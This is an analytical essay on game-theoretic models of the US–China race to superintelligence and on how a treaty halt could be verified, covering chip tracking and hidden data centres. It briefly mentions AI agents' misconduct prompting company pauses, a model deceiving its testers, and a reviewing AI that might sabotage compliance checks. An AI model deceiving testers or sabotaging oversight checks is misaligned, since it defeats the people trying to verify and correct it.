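In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, but to race if the other races. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, presents a model that can produce either situation.

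Two countries choose once, without seeing each other's choice, between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One country gets AGI first and receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* from the added risk of catastrophe.

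The tables below use *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, which are only illustrative. Each cell gives the payoff to the country choosing the row, then the payoff to its rival. With *c* = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 7, 7 | 4.2, 7.8 |
| Accelerate | 7.8, 4.2 | 6, 6 |

With *c* = 3, it is a trust dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
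|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 7, 7 | 2.2, 5.8 |
| Accelerate | 5.8, 2.2 | 4, 4 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.8 here, but loses *c*. Cheating on a rival that holds back is therefore worthwhile only if *c* is below 1.8. But accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival in both tables, because the rival has already exposed everyone to the danger. Two countries may race in either game, so racing doesn't show that they would refuse to stop together. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

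The model also shows how much trust is enough. If a country believes that its rival will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is the better choice when

t × c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With *c* = 2, the country must be 90% sure that its rival will stop. With *c* = 3 it must be 60% sure, and with *c* = 9 only 20% sure. Persuading both governments that the danger is great can therefore reduce how much they need to trust each other.

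Holding back in this model is closer to the slower pace that Amodei wants than to a halt, since one of the countries will develop AGI anyway. Under a working halt, nobody builds superintelligence unless somebody cheats, and a government tempted to cheat has to compare victory with catastrophe. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50%, cheating is worthwhile only if catastrophe would be less bad than victory would be good. At a 10% chance, cheating is worthwhile if catastrophe would be less than nine times as bad as victory would be good, and at 1%, if it would be less than 99 times as bad.

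Fear of Chinese dominance gives the United States a reason to race if China races, but not to cheat on a halt that China is keeping, because China cannot win if it has stopped. A government might still cheat if it trusted its own developers to keep the risk very low, or if it valued world leadership so highly that it would accept even a 10% chance of disaster. Its decision would depend on what its leaders believed about the risk, even if they were wrong.

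### Cutting safety by degrees

Developers can also give up safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

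A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

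s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Safety is lower when there are more teams, when they dislike each other more, and when taking risks matters more than skill (a low μ). Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
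|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams take more risks when they know they are weak or that a rival is close behind, so knowing more about capabilities makes a disaster more likely. This seems to count against openness about capabilities, though many proposals for cooperation call for openness. Countries in a trust dilemma need to know whether their rival has stopped, and inspectors checking for this would probably learn something about its capabilities too. Countries negotiating a halt therefore have some reason to share evidence of compliance without publishing their full capabilities.

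At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. People who would much rather live under a rival than go extinct would therefore take fewer risks than the rows with that enmity suggest. Those rows are a better guide to a contest among bitter enemies, or among companies whose managers expect to be ruined whether a rival wins or a disaster happens.

### Choices made more than once

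Governments can change course in response to what others do. Abraham and colleagues also considered a game with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive. Each country agrees to hold back for as long as the other does, and if one accelerates, both accelerate from then on. A country that cheats therefore gets a head start of only one round.

If the two countries earn the same from their AI in the meantime at either pace, it follows from the report's conditions that cooperation can last when

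c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *c* was 1, too low to outweigh a head start worth 1.8. But if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any one round, a one-round head start is worth only 0.18, and cooperation becomes stable. It stays stable until the chance per round rises above about 56%. A round is effectively the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, so an agreement made years before AGI is much easier to keep than one made months before. Faster detection has the same effect as a longer wait because it shortens each round.

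Earnings before AGI arrives can affect whether a rival would race, because a company with a better AI system usually earns more from it and so is more tempted to accelerate alone. When AGI is a long way off, lasting cooperation in the model mainly requires that two countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. This could be true if a race mainly makes both spend more on chips without changing their market shares, but not if faster progress brings in enough new customers to pay for itself.

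In the models in Philip Root's paper on sabotage, also for RAND, repeated play worsened the competition, as did "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repetition alone, but in both, cooperation requires each side to see the shared danger as large.

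Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are investing faster in AI while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty will make people wait. The paper models the race as a continuous-time contest in which each country chooses when to move and may lose its chance by waiting. A country in that position could sincerely intend to stop before the dangerous stage and still never feel safe enough to stop.

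### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad a loss of control must be before a self-interested state would choose to pause. Two of the seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not undergone peer review, but anyone can check the mathematics. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on five quantities:

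- Δ is the leader's lead in capability, which is 0 if the two are level.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. It is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C.
- σ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins.
- *s* is the winner's chance of keeping control, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced.

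The assumed 15% risk from racing draws on surveys of researchers but does not come directly from any of them. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, respondents put the total chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>)

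Racing against a state that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. When the two are level and σ = 0.1, the racing state wins 82% of the time and the pausing one 18%. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where *s′* is the rival's safety. Now let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *P*<sub>R</sub> its chance when it races alone, and *P*<sub>S</sub> its chance when it pauses alone. Comparing the payoffs shows that the state will match a rival's pause if

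P<sub>R</sub>(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(P<sub>R</sub> − P)

The left side is the chance that the state wins and then loses control, multiplied by the fall from victory to catastrophe. The right side is the extra chance of winning that it would get by racing, multiplied by the winner's advantage. If the rival races, the state will pause alone when

P<sub>S</sub>(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ sW(P − P<sub>S</sub>)

Here the left side is the catastrophe it avoids in the cases where it wins despite pausing, and the right side is the value of the victories it gives up. An intermediate line in the paper's appendix has *s* − 1 − *sW* where the algebra gives *sW*, but the final formulas are correct. They produce the following thresholds:

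| State | W | σ | Matches a pause if C is above | Pauses alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with rival | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level with rival | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level with rival | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader by 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 (always matches) | 1.4 |
| Follower by 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", according to which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state could do better by changing its choice alone:

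- In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both race. Two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 are in this world if *C* is below 1.6.
- In *Trust*, both may race or both may pause, and either outcome is stable. The same two states are here if *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In *Safe Harmony*, the only stable outcome is that both pause. They reach it when *C* is above 8.9.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races. With a lead of 0.2, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

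A state with a lead gives up little by pausing, because it will probably win anyway, but the follower must fear catastrophe much more before it will join in. If the model is roughly right, American officials who are willing to pause cannot assume that their Chinese counterparts are willing too. The longer lead that Anthropic wants would make a Chinese refusal more likely at moderate values of *C*. At higher values, it would remove the need for trust, because the leader would pause whatever the follower did, and the follower would then prefer to pause too.

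### What the model leaves out

In this model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence safely and win. Several of the model's results depend on this assumption. Suppose instead that a state that stops does not build superintelligence, and two stopped states each end up halfway between victory and total defeat, with a payoff of 0.5. A state that broke the halt would certainly win, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Keeping to the halt is better if *C* exceeds 2.3, so a joint halt can still be stable.

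A state would never benefit from stopping while its rival raced. If two evenly matched states with W = 1 both raced, each would expect 0.425 − 0.15C, whereas a state that stopped alone would expect −0.15C. However terrible the catastrophe, stopping alone would not make it less likely, and the state would give up its chance of winning. Safe Harmony and Subversion disappear, leaving only the worlds of Preemption and Trust. The high-*C* results of the original model therefore support careful development more than they support a halt.

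A state that stopped alone could still reduce the danger if its rival depended on copying it. If the estimates of leakage from American to Chinese companies are right, an American stop would also slow China. Neither version of the model includes this effect.

The model also treats risk oddly, because a state that takes more risk automatically moves faster. If the risk from racing is 30% rather than 15%, each of two evenly matched states will pause if the other does once *C* exceeds 0.6, but will pause alone only if *C* exceeds 21. More dangerous technology makes a state less willing to stop alone, because its rival would gain so much speed by taking the risk. Skipping safety tests may speed a state up, but much of the danger could come from the technology itself and give no state an advantage.

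In the paper's model, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is, although the paper presents it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Someone who doubts that superintelligence can be built has a different reason not to race, which is that they might spend the money and get nothing.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge further simplifications in their model. It assumes that states choose only once, but if they could choose repeatedly, they might pause only until more safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. More competitors would probably make a joint pause harder. Continuing with more attention to safety might also be rational, though Roussel and colleagues expect this only in very specific circumstances. Politicians facing an election may care more about the next two years than about their country's long-term interest.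 However, Roussel and colleagues expect doubt about who is ahead to make a pause more likely, and estimates of the American lead in late 2026 differ by months.

The most important number, *C*, is an assumption. A value of 1.6 means a catastrophe is worse than total defeat by 1.6 times the difference between total victory and total defeat. Many people would set *C* far higher for extinction, but others would not. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Someone who sincerely holds that attitude would set *C* at zero or lower.

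Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of *C* is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a YouGov poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

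This is good evidence of wider concern, but it reveals little about *C*, because polls mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is, which bears on *s* in the model, and citizens do not decide whether to race. American policy has also moved the other way since then. Rendall and colleagues note that cuts in early 2025 targeted the majority of federal employees working on AI, including those working on AI safety. The incidents of summer 2026 may have frightened officials more than any survey did, but the governments of the two countries that matter most have not said that they would accept a halt.

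### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to get there before the Americans. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the race and calls the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes in a race.

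There is some evidence that China would race. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cited his plan to argue that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Rendall and colleagues cite in a note an October 2025 NBC News article on growing talk of superintelligence in China. Wu's roadmap shows that a major Chinese developer has the ambition and some of the money, though it doesn't show what the state would do. A government that was racing would also have good reasons not to announce it.

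None of this directly tests the claim that China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped. Chinese developers trail the American frontier by several months and learn a great deal from it. From outside, a country content to follow might look much the same as one racing as hard as it could with too few chips. Even if China is not racing now, it may be unwilling to stop. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fear-mongering, and the state adviser Gao Wen put development first. But Gao also wants to restrict systems that rewrite their own goals, which suggests that Chinese officials might accept a narrower limit, particularly if it did not come with American chip controls.

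The United States looks less likely to stop when seen from Beijing than China does when seen from Washington. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the announced American aim of "global AI dominance". They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which suggests that it is not consistently racing. But a Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American promise would hear the slogans too. In the payoff tables, such talk lowers the *t* that China assigns to American restraint. China may then race for the reason Americans already attribute to it, an outcome that Rendall and colleagues fear.

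Other countries matter as well. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors determines what happens to everyone. Roussel and colleagues consider only two states, on the grounds that computing power and talent are enormously concentrated. That is reasonable for the next few years but less so for a halt lasting decades, because better algorithms may eventually let many more developers reach superintelligence with ordinary hardware.

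Governments have a reason to share what they learn about alignment whether or not a rival would agree to stop, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing makes a race less dangerous and signals that a country would rather avoid one, though it does not prove that the country would stop.

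### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have at least begun to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

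US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, before a trip to Shenzhen for the APEC summit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The follow-up meeting does not appear to have taken place in Shenzhen, but Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

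Neither government has publicly put limits on development on the agenda, and according to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue is therefore weak evidence that either country would stop, though it could still help if it changed what the two governments believe. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires a shared view of the danger and a way to confirm that the other side is keeping its word. Joint work on testing could produce that shared view, since officials who see the same model deceive its testers will find it harder to disagree about the risk. An incident channel could prevent either side from mistaking a false alarm for an attack. Checking that a rival has slowed down would require much more access than either side has offered.

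### Pauses by companies

Companies face a similar choice, but with more competitors and smaller gaps between them. The top four American companies were close to one another in the March 2026 ratings, and in all these models restraint is hardest when competitors are close. Even so, during 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks.

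These decisions show that a leading company can pause without first getting a promise from its rivals, so competition does not make every pause impossible. But most of the pauses followed misconduct by the companies' own agents, which could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. That gave the companies a private reason to stop, whereas the danger from superintelligence falls mostly on others. The pauses were also short compared with the year or two that Amodei considers useful. A company stopping because a rival had stopped would be better evidence of a trust dilemma.

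Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It may still pause when it sees a serious danger, as it did this year, but its rivals can no longer count on it to do so. A promise gives rivals little reason to slow down if the company can withdraw it when competition intensifies, which is when they would most need to rely on it. The law could solve this problem among American companies by punishing any that continued development. No court could enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each would have to rely on what it could observe the other doing and on its own power to respond.

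## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

The most detailed plan for verifying and enforcing a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025. It contains the full text of a draft treaty and explains the reasons for each article and which older treaties the article draws on. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will is missing.

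### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft bars members from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that ability, so the working rules concern things they can measure, mainly training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
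|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their limit is low enough that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Companies could keep running these models but could not train them much further.

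The draft also requires members, within 120 days, to register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and put it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold fits the training limits, since 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus, and a technical body does the daily work.

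### Finding the chips

A government planning to cheat could leave some chips off its register. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI could trace to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. There are therefore enough chips for a large secret project, and a cheating government's main problem is housing and powering them without anyone noticing.

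Hiding a data centre is difficult at the scale of frontier training. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). A site that size needs power lines, substations and cooling plants that show up in satellite images. Even a site with 10,000 chips, drawing about 10 MW, has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In the one open study of this kind of detection, a program that searched for data centres found all those above 10 MW but missed all four below it.

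Smaller sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are not much more useful, because cryptocurrency mines draw the same kind of steady load and there are many small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

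A determined state could also hide a larger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The reactors on some aircraft carriers could power a cluster of that size. Data centres could also be hidden underwater, and before *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect. A cheater could instead spread training over many small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that this weakens some ways of finding hidden sites, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose the clusters.

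Insiders may be the best source of evidence about a secret project. If everyone who knew about a project had an independent 1% chance of exposing it each year, a project known to 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one known to 20 would have an 18% chance. The real chances could be much lower, because a state would pick loyal staff and threaten them. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum to raise these chances. But if AI agents come to do most of the work, few people will know enough to report the project.

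New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the special memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. A secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access to its factories too. The draft would stop production at any factory inspectors could not monitor.

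### Checking what known data centres do

A cheater could also use registered chips and pass off forbidden training as the permitted use of an old model. Inspectors would watch with cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the owner's declared work. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off.

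Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures technically sufficient because inspectors can always resort to a shutdown. But a shutdown works only while the host government cooperates, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Military and intelligence data centres are the obvious place to cheat, yet the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to them, partly to make the treaty easier to accept.

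If models below the limit can do forbidden research, inspectors need to know what people are using them for. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments were inventing successful training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests monitoring use with automated filters that read each model's inputs and outputs. Users might disguise their requests, though, and because running a model takes few chips, the filters would have to cover nearly every cluster.

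### How better algorithms wear down a compute limit

Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit protects less each year. Suppose the limit is *k* times below what a dangerous system needs today, and algorithms cut that need *g*-fold a year. The limit stops working after *t* years, when g<sup>t</sup> = k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

| Yearly gain (g) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
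|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The threefold rate is a historical average that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Ho and others. The two faster rates are only illustrations. But progress can come in jumps. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, and another jump like that would use up 1.8 years of margin at the threefold rate. A *g* of 60 would require slightly more than two such advances in a single year. That seems extreme for human researchers but less so if AI does most of the research.

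Algorithmic progress could also be slower under a halt. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several major innovations depends on the scale of training. If these innovations help less in small training runs, a compute limit would also reduce the gains from better algorithms.

The value of *k* is even less certain, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. With the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a *k* of 100 means that danger begins at 10<sup>26</sup>. If it begins at 10<sup>25</sup>, the margin at threefold progress is about two years instead of four. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10<sup>27</sup>. If danger begins at 10<sup>26</sup>, those bans would allow some dangerous runs from the start, and the proposals would have to rely on licensing to stop them.

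Better algorithms also make hidden clusters more useful. The next table takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the dangerous amount today and assumes chips run at half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues do. The last column applies three years of threefold algorithmic progress.

| H100-equivalents | Would others find it? | Time to a dangerous system today | Time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Probably, even if a state hid it | 12 days | 10 hours |
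| 10,000 | Usually, unless a state hid it | 117 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | Doubtful | 3.2 years | 43 days |
| 100 | Unlikely | 32 years | 14 months |
| 16 | No need to register it | 200 years | 7 years |

Inspectors could easily miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which is too slow to pose much of a threat today but would pose a serious threat after three years. Cheaters would also benefit from more efficient chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Together with better algorithms, this would cut the electricity needed for a dangerous run almost fivefold each year.

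Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, though the council would have to approve the change within 30 days. But lower limits would affect more harmless users, and inspectors would still struggle to find the small clusters that the new limits covered.

### Limits on research

The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Members would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. They would leave alone research on AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

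Successful restrictions on research could add far more time than a lower compute limit. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would reduce *g* from 3 to about 1.12, and the margin at k = 100 would grow from 4.2 years to 42. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If it slowed only by half, the margin would be 8.4 years.

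Forbidden research is much harder to detect than forbidden training. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft does not require anyone to register a cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a cheater would eventually want more chips. The list of approved methods stops people from using a secret discovery on the large clusters that inspectors watch, though not on hidden ones.

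Scher describes 28 ways to check or increase compliance with research limits. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at exposing secret projects, and automated code review would be best for known companies. Inspectors could also interview the people able to advance the frontier, who probably number in the tens of thousands at most. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

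Automated review could keep trade secrets from human inspectors, but only if nobody can trick the reviewing AI and it does not sabotage the checks. Governments could also misuse these tools for surveillance and political repression. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research, and the small size of the experiments is a good reason for doubt.

### When a member breaks the agreement

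A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves one, the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory or a finding that they had cheated.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text related to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council that can approve inspections by majority vote, so no single country could block one. The United States and China may not be willing to let other countries outvote them. If each had a veto instead, using it to block an inspection would at least make the other more suspicious, and both would continue to gather their own intelligence.

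Penalties start with sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities. Treaty members promise not to retaliate against necessary and proportionate action, but a nuclear power would be unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own data centres. Enforcement against the United States or China would therefore depend on much the same threats as deterrence without a treaty, although inspections would provide better evidence and the treaty would define more clearly what is forbidden.

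A government that openly defied the agreement could move faster than any of these procedures by expelling the inspectors and training on its registered chips. A single site with 100,000 of these chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 12 days, though experiments and further training would take longer. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and to remove or disable its large clusters during that time, but a country trying to win a race would not wait.

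Scher and colleagues discuss stronger safeguards against withdrawal. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also destroy their chips and chip factories, after which rebuilding enough for a dangerous project might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues left destruction out because it would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI, and they included only minimal deterrents. This leaves other countries very little time to react if a member withdraws. Shared switches would give them more time while preserving those benefits.

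### Countries that stay outside

MIRI argues that a halt can work before every country joins, as long as its members control the supply of chips. Members would sell no AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders, monitor the data centres that outsiders rent, and forbid their own citizens to help with banned research anywhere. The chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes. Those that refused would face trade restrictions, and would also face sabotage if they approached superintelligence.

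MIRI concedes that countries outside the agreement could still undermine a halt. They could hire researchers whose work had become illegal at home, or host secret projects for member countries. Their companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for monitoring. They could also improve algorithms until a small stock of chips was enough to build advanced AI, though MIRI thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

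Chip wear offers less protection than MIRI suggests. If an outsider lost a quarter of its chips every year but its algorithms became three times as efficient, its remaining chips could still do 2.25 times as much each year as the year before. Its total capability would shrink only if its algorithms improved by a factor of less than about 1.33 a year. The coalition must therefore slow research outside its borders as well as cut off the supply of chips, and most of its tools for slowing research are less reliable than export controls.

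MIRI's argument also requires both the United States and China to join, since China trails by only months. Scher and colleagues expect that if both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The argument is quite strong for a coalition of the two countries and their close allies, which would control almost the whole supply of advanced chips. It is much weaker for a coalition without China, because China already makes some AI chips.

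Middle powers could instead start a coalition without either superpower. One plan would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. They would jointly impose heavier penalties as a country's AI research became more dangerous, up to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases would claim a right of self-defence. Each superpower could eventually weaken the other by joining, which might persuade both to accept inspections like those MIRI proposes.

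This would give middle powers more influence than they have in Amadori and colleagues' model. Some of them have leverage, especially the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan if they coordinate their controls on chip-making. But a coalition could pass both 20% tests without including any country essential to making chips, and it would then have to rely on ordinary trade for leverage.

The United States and China could also retaliate economically or withdraw military protection. A superpower that expected to gain a decisive advantage within a year or two might accept even severe sanctions and speed up development, and middle powers could not credibly threaten force against a nuclear state. The plan is therefore most promising well before either superpower thinks it is close to superintelligence.

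### What arms control achieved

Inspectors have been good at watching sites they know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its work supports the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members and is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed.

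Undeclared sites have been much harder to monitor. Iraq worked on a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared facilities. Satellite images and documents from other governments helped inspectors investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, while India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand short-notice inspections anywhere, but none has done so.

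The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Western governments learned a great deal about the programme from defectors, which supports Scher and colleagues' emphasis on whistleblowers, but the case also shows how long a large secret programme can last.

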